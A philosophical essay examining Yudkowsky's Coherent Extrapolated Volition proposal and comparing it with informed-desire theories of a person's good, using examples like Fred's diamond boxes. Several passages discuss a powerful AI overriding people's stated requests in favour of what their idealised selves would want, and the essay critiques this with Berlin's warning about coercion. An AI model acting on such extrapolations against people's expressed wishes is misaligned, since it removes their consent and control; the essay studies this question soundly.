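# What people want and what they would want: Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and the conditions it should hold fixed

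## The 2004 proposal and the terms it uses

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should try to do. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more like the people they wish to be, which may differ from what they ask for now. Yudkowsky is a self-taught American writer on AI and ethics. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short biography, describes him as a research fellow and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was called the Singularity Institute in 2004.

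Yudkowsky wrote for people who might design such a machine, but his proposal rests on an ethical claim that does not depend on machines. The claim is that, in one sense of "want", people can be mistaken about what they want, and somebody else might work out the right answer for them.

### The question, and why a list of principles does not settle it

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) divides the building of a safe superintelligence into three problems. One is keeping a goal stable in a system that rewrites itself. Another, which he calls the hard part, is finding a design that does not wipe out the human species by default. The essay addresses the third, which is what to ask of the machine once it works. He places this problem between the other two in difficulty and compares it to explaining why one wants to fly to London, rather than how a Boeing 747 works. He also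 thought discussing it was a dangerous amusement. On the mailing list for the idea, anyone who wanted to argue about what CEV would decide first had to donate to the institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $200 for a year.

The natural first answer is to write a short list of moral principles into the machine. Yudkowsky has several complaints about this. A principle such as "keep people from harm" works on a human student because the student already shares most of the feelings that tell us how to take it, and a machine built from nothing would share none of them. Even a perfect transfer would leave things out. He pictures human motivation as a sum, U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + ..., with a term for each of hundreds of drives. Ten commandments would give the machine, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms and nothing in place of U11 to U245. It might then protect everyone at the cost of their liberty,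 with nothing in its goals to weigh against that. (He grants that human psychology does not really run on utility functions. The sum is there to show the size of the gap.)

Yudkowsky also objects that the people who write the list may be mistaken, as people who saw nothing wrong with slavery were, and that a fixed list does not allow for discovering the mistake later. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on Arbital, an explanatory website to which he contributed, makes the same point with the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky also argues that programmers have no special standing to decide for everyone else. He imagines advising al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He would not tell them to write in their own principles, so he thinks he should not write in his.

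A longer list would partly answer the argument about missing drives, and a procedure for amending the list would answer the argument about error. But that procedure needs a standard for telling improvements from other changes. Yudkowsky wants to base the standard on what the people concerned would think if they had learned and reflected more.

Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a statement of his positions written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, repeats that programmers should not load an AI with libertarianism, socialism or the goal of making people happy. Hanson objected that a preference for a very abstract procedure is still the programmer's own preference, and that many people would see imposing it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that a person who chooses to divide a pie fairly among three people has behaved better than one who grabs all of it, even if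 both act on what they value. In 2004 he had conceded part of Hanson's point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The proposal is therefore not neutral, and Yudkowsky can claim at most that it favours him less than a list of his own convictions would.

### The sentence and its four conditions

Yudkowsky compresses the proposal into one long sentence, which he calls poetic. It defines CEV as "our wish" under four conditions, each of them a change that the extrapolation makes to a person:

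- "knew more": the person has the facts that bear on the choice;
- "thought faster": the person has had longer to think and, by a stipulation of Yudkowsky's, also thinks better;
- "were more the people we wished we were": the person has changed those parts of themselves that they would change if they could;
- "had grown up farther together": the person has developed in the company of others, and not alone in a padded cell.

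The rest of the sentence covers how to use the results. The machine should act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and leave options open where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made. It should act where different people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The closing words, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", give people some control over the method. A desire counts only if the person would want it to count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself.

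When a reader asked how anyone could carry this out, Yudkowsky said he was imagining a detailed model of each person's mind. The machine would try to approximate the result of inserting new knowledge into a person, having them sit and think for a year, or looking at their opinions after fifty more years of growing up.

Another reader asked why the goal should not simply come from whoever is wisest. Yudkowsky answered that the procedure would need a standard of wisdom before it could start, and that it could not take this standard from the wiser self, because it would need the standard to identify that self. One can ask which definition of wisdom a person would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting person the same question, tracking how far each round has moved from the start. On this view, knowledge and thinking time are good starting points because they assume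 less about what is good, though according to Arbital even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

### Decision, volition and three measures

The essay distinguishes a person's decision, which is what they actually choose or ask for now, from their volition, which is what they want once their mistakes are corrected. In its example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. His decision is box A and his volition is box B. Extrapolation means working out a volition by modelling the person with specified changes, in this case by imagining that Fred knows where the diamond is and asking which box he would choose.

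Yudkowsky calls the procedure that does the extrapolating a "dynamic". It takes a description of someone's mind and outputs a volition. Calling a procedure a dynamic doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates well. Yudkowsky gives the example of one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. The initial dynamic is the first one the programmers run. It has to work well enough to ask people what they would like in its place, and they might choose a constitution, a legislative procedure or some quite different software.

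Three further terms measure how an extrapolation has turned out. Yudkowsky calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled.

Spread is the extent to which the result of extrapolation is unpredictable or could turn out differently. For example, a person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute today. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if given one but would complain indignantly about wanting one if not. Muddle can occur without spread, since it may be possible to predict confidently that the person will complain either way.

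Distance is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now. The person's actual decision is at distance zero. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred presumably would about the diamond. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious. At long distance, they would find it blankly incomprehensible. Yudkowsky allows a human acting for someone else to use only short distances, but he wants an AI to be able to look further.

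Yudkowsky says an AI that encounters too much spread or muddle should leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

### What became of the proposal

Yudkowsky wrote in the opening paragraph that the essay would stay reasonably current until late June 2004, then added in brackets that it had become obsolete in two days. He had noticed that he was treating CEV both as a way of asking humanity what it wants and as a description of a good place to live. In the essay he had tied the machine's influence to how much people agreed, much as a political compromise would. He now made those rules optional, because people who have to compromise about everything, including how to stop compromising, might never get away from the programmers' first design. He left the old rules in the text beside the correction and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

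Yudkowsky kept the proposal, at least as an ideal. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, his aim is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species", where a reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles no longer conflict. Arbital still presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, provided its builders can make it pursue a very complicated goal exactly. The same page calls CEV unsuitable for a first AI because the machine would act on its own in an open-ended way, the goal involves recursion, and the machine might first need to be good at understanding what people mean. The page recommends starting with a system limited to particular tasks. In a note added there in 2023, Yudkowsky doubted that humans at their present level of intelligence should try to implement CEV at all, however long they deliberated.

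Those are mostly doubts about whether anyone could build what the proposal describes. They leave open whether a person's extrapolated volition would be the right guide if we could know it.

### One person and many

An individual's extrapolated volition is what that person would want under the stated conditions. Strictly, CEV is the part on which humanity's extrapolated volitions agree. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki page on the community blog that Yudkowsky founded, notes that people often use "CEV" to mean what an idealised version of one person would want. It also quotes his remark that "coherent" does not promise that anyone's extrapolated volition will be coherent. The word means that the machine should act only on the coherent parts.

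Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In the essay's example, a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Arbital, which uses "want*" for what people would want after extrapolation, supposes that nearly everyone would want* not to be turned into paperclips, but that people might still disagree about pizza toppings however much they reflected. The machine should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene over pizza toppings.

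Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing in this sense, and he forbids the programmers to force an answer. He still expects some agreement, because he thinks many quarrels rest on factual errors or bad reasoning, and that the hatreds of hostile peoples cancel out while the goodwill of someone like Gandhi adds up. These reasons are thin support, and he calls his own impression that most people wish to be better than they are "worthless reasoning".

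Yudkowsky thinks that having the machine serve each person's volition separately might be a good place to end, but a bad place to begin. Someone has to set the rules for how individuals affect one another, and if each volition governs only its own share, nobody has the power to revise those rules. He starts with a collective procedure because it can decide to split into individual ones, and that step can't be made in reverse.

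The drawback is that a majority may do terrible things. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would let people create sentient beings and torture them, over the protests of the other 20%. Bargaining does not obviously help. One suggestion on Arbital was to borrow a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which parties negotiate and a randomly drawn dictator decides if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that the majority would concede almost anything to avoid the draw if 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. The draw would then have an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1, against an expected gain of at most 0.99 from all the other possible dictators. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in the same 2023 note where he expressed his doubts.

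Someone who asks only about a single person can set all of this aside, and that question is much older than CEV. Philosophers had long defined a person's good as what that person would want for themselves if fully informed and rational, a view called a full-information theory. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists the versions by John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the closest antecedents of Yudkowsky's idea.

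The moral weight of the proposal also seems to come from the individual case. Yudkowsky is willing to take the reply he would give under the four conditions and "call it the right answer". But he says that humanity's CEV has no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

The hard question arises even for one person. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who comes from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would write for one. Fred already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips, though he may not know what a paperclip is. But to write the code, he would need years of science, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. The Freds who resulted from these changes would have rejected many of their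 islands' beliefs, and they would not all write the same program. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of them, but does not answer. If Fred would not, something besides their better information has to explain why their answer counts as his.

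## What people want and what they would want

Yudkowsky begins with a choice between two boxes because, unlike writing the code for an AI, it would not take Fred far from his present self. Fred has asked for box A, but the diamond he wants is in box B. Yudkowsky lists what a well-meaning bystander who knew this could do: tell Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. He rules out only the reply that nothing is wrong because Fred chose box A and got it.

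### Four accounts of the mistake

Most people would agree that something is the matter, but it is harder to say what. The essay offers four accounts:

- Disappointment: Fred was disappointed when he opened box A and would have been happier opening box B.
- Regret: we can predict that Fred will look back on choosing box A and wish he had chosen box B, and that he will be satisfied if he chooses box B.
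- Description: Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked box A only because he guessed that it fitted that description.
- Informed choice: if Fred had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

Yudkowsky presents these as ways of stating one problem, and in his story they all favour box B. But they are different claims, and with small changes to the story they no longer all favour the same box. The table shows which box each account favours in the original story and in three variations.

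| Case | Disappointment | Regret | Description | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's case | B | B | B | B |
| Box A holds a glass copy that Fred will never tell from a diamond | Neither | Neither | B | B |
| Burglars come for the diamond and injure Fred | B | A | B | A, if he knows about the burglars |
| The diamond belongs to a neighbour; Fred would refuse it if he knew, but he will never find out | B | B | B | A |

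The glass copy separates how things seem to Fred from how they are. If the only problem in the original case was a bad feeling, a good enough fake fixes it. Someone who thinks Fred is still cheated has to rely on the description he had in mind or on what he would have chosen.

An easier way to prevent bad feelings would be for the bystander to hand Fred the empty box together with a drug that makes him love empty boxes. Fred would then feel neither disappointment nor regret. Arbital's principle for the moral version of this case is that taking a pill that changes your moral opinions does not make a wrong act right. Something similar seems true of wants. Fred's later satisfaction is evidence that he got what he wanted only if nobody has tampered with him.

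The burglar example shows that what Fred would choose if informed depends on how much information we add. He would choose box B if he knew only where the diamond is, but box A if he also knew what will happen next week. The essay's fourth account mentions a single "question of simple fact", but CEV's condition "knew more" has no such limit.

For CEV, the neighbour's diamond is the most important of these cases. In the original story, the missing fact changes only Fred's view of how to get the diamond, whereas here it changes whether he wants it. The description account keeps his aim fixed and corrects the means, while the informed-choice account lets the aim change too. Someone could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about the diamond and still deny that a Fred with different aims speaks for the original Fred.

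The two accounts agree again if Fred wanted "a diamond I may honestly take" all along, rather than just any diamond. But once we redescribe his want this way, there is no obvious place to stop. Perhaps he wants the diamond so he can sell it, the money to mend his boat, and the boat to feed his family. If the deepest description is the one that counts, the bystander could give him fish instead. To find out which description Fred had in mind, we would have to ask what he would choose if he could satisfy one but not another, which is again a question about informed choice.

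Yudkowsky uses the same two boxes to explain "knew more", so his official account appears to be informed choice, though regret still has some role. He suspects that if people could routinely modify themselves, we would treat Fred's predictable regret after a change of character much like his predictable regret about box A. He also imagines distant future selves warning present people that they will regret something.

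### What "would want" adds to "want"

Yudkowsky's essay on CEV treats what people would want as one sense of what they want. It introduces volition as a sense in which Fred "may be said to want box B", and it contrasts volition with his decision. Yudkowsky points out that when the informed Fred is so close to the real one, we skip the extrapolation and simply say that Fred wants box B. Arbital's term "want*", by contrast, makes the extrapolated attitude look different from ordinary wanting.

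Whether we say that Fred wants box B or that he would want it affects how much the person who gives it to him has to justify. If he already wants it, the giver is serving a want he has, but if he only would want it, the giver has to explain why a want that nobody has should guide what happens to him. Saying that he already wants it is natural in the diamond case and strained in the case of the AI code, so the diamond example can make the AI case seem more credible than it should.

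In a post to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky recalled that expected utility began as a summary of choices, and that in the original mathematics "wanting is deduced from deciding". If someone's decisions obey certain consistency rules, we can describe them as the choices of a person who gives each outcome a value, weights that value by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total.

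Suppose Fred values the diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, and thinks the probability that the diamond is in box A is p. Box A then has an expected value of p and box B of 1 − p, so he asks for A whenever p is above one half. Once he learns that the diamond is in box B, p falls to 0 and he asks for B, though his values haven't changed. His request for box A could come from a fondness for that box or from a mistaken belief about the diamond, so the request alone doesn't show that he values the box. To find out, we would need to see which box he asks for after someone shows him the contents.

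In these terms, correcting p while leaving the values alone is a modest kind of extrapolation, and we can fairly say that Fred wanted the result. When it turns out that the neighbour owns the diamond, we could still say this by supposing that Fred always put a negative value on theft. That becomes less plausible as the changes grow. Arbital imagines someone who wants revenge on the Capulets and would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The talk may correct a belief about consequences, or it may lead him to care about something he did not care about before. We can say with confidence that he wanted peace all along only if the talk just corrected a belief.

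What someone would want is also easy to confuse with what they will want later. A forecast of what Fred will want in ten years has to account for whatever will happen to him, such as a head injury, an advertising campaign or the drug that makes him love empty boxes. An extrapolation includes only the changes that someone has specified, which may never happen. Fred may never learn where the diamond was and so keep wishing for box A, even though he would have wanted box B if he had known.

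What a person would want is also not always good for that person. LessWrong's short entry on CEV describes the aim as acting "in our best interests" and then explains this as doing what we want rather than what we tell the machine to do, but serving people's interests and doing what they want are different aims. A woman who knows what donating a kidney involves may want to give one to her brother, although it will leave her worse off. A theory of her own good has to exclude that want or include some account of how the gift benefits her, so full-information theories count only what she would want for herself. CEV has no such restriction, so Fred's wish that nobody turn the solar system into paperclips counts even if that would happen long after his death.

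What someone would want may differ from what they would say if we asked. Arbital illustrates extrapolation with a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is only lemonade, so you bring that because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about why they asked. Lemonade will do if your friend was thirsty, but probably not if they needed the orange juice for a cake.

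You could call from the kitchen and ask, which would usually be better than guessing. The answer would be evidence about your friend's volition but would not settle it, because people misjudge what they would want in circumstances they have not thought about. Asking is harder to rely on in another of Yudkowsky's cases. Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant when box A turns out to be empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled in this case and does not claim that any one of these reactions shows what Fred really wants.

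### Whose want, and for whom

If we have specified the conditions and modelled the person, we can ask what the idealised self wants for itself or what it wants for the actual person. In the diamond example, the answer to both questions is box B. Often the answers differ, and an objection on LessWrong shows why.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, argues that knowledge removes many of the wants it is supposed to refine. It gives the example that nobody would watch a film they already knew. A curious person who learned everything would lose the desire to find things out, so an extrapolation that adds knowledge would seem to give curiosity no weight. A reader replied that the idealised selves only have to say what their earlier, less informed selves should want, just as someone who has no desire to see a film again may still recommend it to a friend.

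The reader's answer matches a distinction that the philosopher Michael Smith drew in *Internal Reasons* (1995). On the example model, a person has reason to do what their fully rational self would do in its own situation. On the advice model, they have reason to do what that self would want them to do in their actual situation. In Smith's case, adapted from Gary Watson, a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake hands. But he is not calm, and if he walks over, he may well lose control and hit the man. A rational self that understood this would advise him to leave the court, even though it would not need to leave itself.

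Peter Railton had already built something like the advice model into his account of a person's good. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated. Milk would be hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would help. Railton introduces Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids, whatever he would like to drink in his own improved condition.

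The example model fails here because of an error that also affects many definitions outside ethics. Robert Shope called it the conditional fallacy in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Someone commits it when they define a fact by what would happen under a certain condition, and overlook that the condition would change the fact. Suppose we define "Fred has a reason to look inside the boxes" as "Fred would want to look if he were fully informed." A fully informed Fred knows where the diamond is and has no need to look. The definition therefore implies that the real Fred has no reason to look, even though his ignorance gives him one.

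The advice model avoids this result because the person who will act is still the actual Fred, who does not know where the diamond is. His informed self can see this and want him to look.

Yudkowsky's essay uses language that fits both models. Its explanation of "knew more" has the informed Fred say "I want box B", which fits the example model. It also imagines future selves calling out to the present to stop, which fits the advice model. Arbital's wording leans towards advice, since it is about what people would want* the AI to do, and the AI will be acting on people as they are. It would help if the proposal said this explicitly, because a machine that gave today's population whatever their idealised selves enjoyed would make the squash player's mistake for everyone.

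An adviser who knows everything about Fred might not care what happens to him, or might care mostly about something else. Railton handles this by having the idealised self imagine taking the actual person's place, which gives it a stake in the outcome. David Sobel raised another problem in 1994, questioning whether a single mind could take in enough to advise well.

A good adviser must also consider what happens when somebody acts on the advice. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter worried that research would lose its point if a process already existed that could answer any question, and asked who would value a Nobel prize in economics once that process had worked out all there was to learn. Another participant replied that if losing the chance of discovery was an important problem for people, a system that aimed to solve their problems would make sure no such oracle was available.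 A third suggested that the system might solve one problem only if humanity solved another on its own. These replies are guesses about what idealised people would recommend, but they show that the advice model can give weight to curiosity. The idealised self could want Fred's life to include curiosity without being curious itself.

The change of model does alter what needs explaining. On the example model, the idealised want was at least Fred's own want with the errors removed, but on the advice model it is a want about Fred, held by someone who knows more than he does. Many real people know more than Fred and have views about how he should live, and he doesn't have to obey them, so we need to explain why this person's want should carry weight with him.

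### Why a hypothetical want should count

The usual answer is that the informed Fred is in a better position to judge. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argued that theories of this kind may not be entitled to that answer. His target is any view on which a person's wants or other responses make things good, provided that the responses occur under suitable conditions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

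1. The theory holds that something is good for Fred because he would want it under idealised conditions.
2. The theory therefore needs a reason for consulting the idealised Fred in preference to the actual one.
3. The natural reason is that idealised conditions make a judge more reliable. We look at a painting in daylight because daylight lets us see the colours that are there.
4. Reliability in this sense means getting closer to a fact that does not depend on the judge's response.
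5. According to the theory, no such fact exists about what is good for Fred. His idealised wants do not detect it; they make it so.
6. The theory therefore cannot use the natural reason. Without another one, its idealisation is ad hoc.

A defender might reply that idealisation gets the cases right. Without it, the theory would imply that the empty box was good for Fred and the milk was good for Lonnie. That explains why a theorist would want to idealise, but not why Fred should care what he would want if he were informed. The reply may even count against the theory. If we can tell that the milk is bad for Lonnie before we consult Lonnie-Plus, perhaps we already have some other idea of what is good for him and are choosing the conditions to match it.

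Many people are attracted to such theories because they want a person's good to connect with that person's own concerns, so that it cannot be something the person doesn't care about. This strengthens the objection, because actual wants already have that connection and each step of idealisation puts it at some risk. The theorist therefore needs to explain what each step gains.

Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). He defends subjectivism, the view that a person's own favouring attitudes ultimately determine what is good for them or what they have reason to do. On his account, the purpose of information is to ensure that the attitude concerns the option as it really is, not to detect an independent value. Someone who has never tasted a fruit may want it because they imagine it is sweet. If it is bitter, they wanted something the fruit does not offer. Once they have tasted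 it, whatever they feel is at least a response to that fruit. A subjectivist can care about this accuracy without believing that the fruit has a value apart from anyone's response.

This seems to me a good answer for the diamond.

 

Fred wanted box A because he thought it held a diamond, and it doesn't. Telling him the truth lets him choose based on what he already cares about. The same reasoning applies to Lonnie's milk, but it justifies less of the rest of Yudkowsky's list. Making Fred more intelligent, or more like the person he wishes to be, might change how he responds to a fruit whose taste he already knows. Those changes need some other justification, and the more they alter Fred, the less obvious it is that the new responses are his.

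Arbital more ambitiously proposes that rightness is the output of a function that starts from what a person now values and takes account of the arguments that might change their mind. This comes closer to the answer that Enoch thought unavailable. The number of apples on a table is likewise the output of a function, counting, though a far simpler one. There can be six apples without a tag marked "6" on any of them, people can miscount them, and a pill that makes someone believe in a seventh does not add one. On this view, if a trustworthy superintelligence told you that after more thought you would not want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether eating them is right.

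On this view, there is a fact for the idealised self to detect, which restores the comparison with daylight. Your present mind fixes the function, and imagining a different mind does not change it, so a pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right. But while everyone agrees on how to count apples, someone still has to say which changes of mind correct an error. The Arbital article addresses this. Some things that change minds, such as a spinning pattern that hacks the brain, are not valid arguments, and the function is supposed to include the conditions we would endorse for telling valid arguments from other influences. Enoch's question then applies to those conditions.

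The most promising reply is that people already hold standards of this kind. Fred is not attached to his guess about the box, and he would be annoyed with a bystander who knew better and kept quiet. People who ask for something because of a belief usually want the request dropped if the belief is false. Fred therefore already accepts having his belief corrected, before any idealisation, which explains why the fact about the diamond counts. But this justifies only as much correction as he accepts. If he rejects one of the conditions, telling him that he would accept it after extrapolation does not help, because he disputes whether to trust the extrapolation.

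*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues more broadly that there is no set of values that a person "really" wants, since a forager who cares about hunting and becoming chief might, in other circumstances, have been a vegetarian mathematician. Upbringing does shape values this way, but CEV extrapolates from a person as he is now, not as he would be after a different childhood. One commenter also pointed out that there can be a fact about what people want even if it depends on a great many circumstances. We could ask what principles people would like to use for deciding in each circumstance. The objection still has some force, because twenty years of study may change a forager as much as a different childhood would have.

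### Real selves and helpful friends

If what people would want counts, somebody can claim to know what Fred would want better than Fred does. Isaiah Berlin warned about this in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, where he discussed political doctrines that divide a person into a real, rational self and an everyday self with passing desires. Rulers who accept this division can ignore what people actually wish and coerce them in the name of their real selves. Berlin allowed that coercing people for the sake of a goal they would pursue if they were more enlightened is sometimes justifiable. He objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion at all, because the real self has willed it.

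In the box example, the warning means that even if Fred would choose box B with more knowledge, he has not chosen it. A better prediction of his choice does not change that. Someone who overrides his request may have good reasons, but does not have his consent.

Yudkowsky devotes a section to this danger. In everyday life, he says, a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are too unreliable at it and evolution has left us too eager to interfere with other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, he argues, others should accept Fred's answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as one of the dangerous exceptions that society recognises.

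Yudkowsky does not extend the rule to very powerful machines. If a genie explained to Fred why his wish was dangerous, then granted it anyway when Fred indignantly ordered it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky would not say that giving Fred the genie had helped him. He sees little moral difference between murdering someone by giving them such a genie and murdering them with a gun.

Both of Yudkowsky's reasons for restraining humans concern human failings, so neither would apply to a machine that predicted people accurately and had no urge to dominate them. Berlin's point would still apply, because it does not depend on anyone predicting badly. However, the genie case shows less than it may appear to, because a person can favour refusing Fred's fatal wish without accepting that he should be forced to live by the wish he ought to have had.

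The bystander's options at the start of the story differ in the same way. Advising Fred, opening the boxes, handing him box B and burning box A all serve one volition, but they treat him very differently. Advising him or opening the boxes leaves the choice with him and turns what he would want into what he actually wants, while burning box A takes the choice away. Secretly moving the diamond gives him both the box he asked for and the thing he wanted in it, but deceives him. To choose among these options, we need to know how Fred would want to be treated when he is wrong, as well as which box he would want.

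Yudkowsky does place one limit on the machine, which should need much stronger grounds for steering people towards something specific than for stopping them from doing something, particularly when the advice comes from a distant self. His example is a future humanity that has an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That may not be a good reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This limit would protect Fred from having an ideal he can't understand imposed on him, but it would protect him less from prohibitions, which many of the rulers Berlin worried about have favoured.

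The dispute has continued into autumn 2026, with Liron Shapira debating Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, an episode of his debate programme. Elmore holds that Yudkowsky did not properly take account of humanity's consent, and Shapira replies that CEV already had consent built into it. They may mean different things by consent. We can learn from an accurate extrapolation whether people would agree once they understood, but somebody has to ask them before we can say that they have agreed.

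## Adding knowledge

Fred would find "knew more" the easiest to accept of the four changes in Yudkowsky's sentence. Yudkowsky explained its appeal in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), a paper that first appeared as a forum post and compares CEV with older theories of a person's good. Suppose a machine has an accurate model of how someone makes decisions. This person is thirsty and reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The model will correctly predict that they drink it. Yudkowsky proposes separating the person's ultimate values from their beliefs about the world, replacing those beliefs with the machine's, and running the model again.

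As with Fred and the two boxes, the new information changes the person's probabilities (P) but not their values (U). If adding knowledge only ever replaced P, it would correct people's means without changing their ends, and hardly anyone would object.

Yudkowsky admits in the same comment that an accurate model of a human being would be highly messy, and that getting a coherent volition out of it would take more than surgery at a single point. A mind may not keep its P and its U in separate places. A good deal also depends on what "knew more" means. Suppose Fred is thinking of leaving his islands to work on a deep-sea trawler. He could know more in at least four ways:

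- a single fact: the boat stays out for nine months, and he had assumed three;
- all the relevant facts: the pay, the injuries, how his mother will manage, what became of the men who went before him;
- vivid awareness of the facts: when he thinks that one man in fifty loses a finger, he sees the hand;
- knowledge from experience: what it is like to have fished for twenty years and to want no other life.

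Yudkowsky's 2004 example added a single fact to what a person knows. One passage on Arbital describes adding "declarative facts and expected outcomes", and another describes adding everything the AI knows. The philosophers who worked on full-information theories also required the knowledge to be vivid, and their critics argued that vividness would not be enough without experience. The trouble mostly grows as more is added, but it starts with single facts.

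### When the object of a want comes apart

Fred likes his food hot. His language has one word for what fresh broth and chilli peppers do to the mouth, and he has never thought of them as two different things. Then he learns that broth is hot because its molecules are moving fast, while chillies contain a chemical that sets off some of the same nerve endings at any temperature. Knowing this, he could want high temperature, spiciness, both or neither. Cold pickled chillies would satisfy him if he wants spiciness but disappoint him if he wants temperature. Arguably, he could also just want the sensation, whatever causes it.

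What Fred learned is true and he may be glad to know it, but it gives no basis for choosing among these wants. His U gave a value to "heat", while the better-informed P contains only temperatures and quantities of a chemical, so somebody has to write a new U before the calculation can start. Adding knowledge therefore changes Fred's end as well as P, because he conceived that end in terms of "heat".

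Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* discusses the problem at greater length. It imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that warmth is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe has no real heat in it. The article instead recommends that, by default, when something you value turns out to be made of something else, you feel about the second thing as you felt about the first. A warm summer is then still better than a cold winter. This seems right for warmth, which turned out to be just one other thing. The article is less definite about people who had lumped chilli peppers together with fireplaces. They might go on valuing both as before, or the discovery might change how they feel about them.

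Arbital says that a wish for consistency could not settle the matter. A confused person who wants to stop being confused can end up valuing heat as physics describes it or not valuing heat at all, and both of the resulting people are consistent and content to stay as they are. The case for keeping the value openly appeals to the intuitions of someone who is still confused, and it would not move a person who had already discarded the value.

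One could ask instead what Fred would have grown up wanting if he had always known the difference. Perhaps his grandmother's broth gave him the taste for heat, which would favour temperature. But a boy who knew the difference might have paid attention to other things at her table, so this question may have several answers too. Or one could let Fred choose as he is, and he might ask for a mixture that gives more weight to one version. That would be a decision, and two equally informed Freds could make it differently. In Yudkowsky's terms, that possible difference adds to the spread, and his rule for spread is to leave options open. At dinner this is easy, since someone can serve both dishes.

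Other wants with this structure matter more. People want to hold one another responsible, and then learn that every choice has a causal history. They want happiness, and learn that it involves neurons firing. Arbital adds wanting itself, because experimenters can show that people's preferences are circular, which makes it unclear what giving them what they want would mean. In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, Fred hopes to grow into "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody, and Yudkowsky supposes that the hope grows stronger even after Fred learns that there are no such beings. That is plausible if Fred cared about being free of hatred. If he cared about becoming pure energy, little is left to extrapolate, and even less may be left of a wish to please a god one no longer believes in.

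### Brandt's and Railton's versions

The American philosopher Richard Brandt meant information to affect people's ends. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he proposed that "good" should mean what it is rational to desire, and that a desire is rational if the person would have it after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) summarises it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person draws on the science of his day, publicly available evidence and the principles of logic, and repeatedly and vividly represents to himself every item of this information that would have a specific effect on his desires. Brandt called the process "value-free reflection". Nobody tells the person what is worth wanting, since a definition of "good" that relied on such judgements would be circular. Suppose Fred dreads the sea because his father talked only about drownings. If the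 dread would fade as he repeatedly went over the real figures, Brandt would count it as irrational.

In Peter Railton's version, quoted in Murphy (1999), a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". He must also be free of cognitive error and of lapses in choosing means to his ends. By this standard, the glass of milk Lonnie wants is not part of his good. Murphy points out that Railton requires full information, while Brandt requires only established facts, and that only Railton asks what a person would want himself to want.

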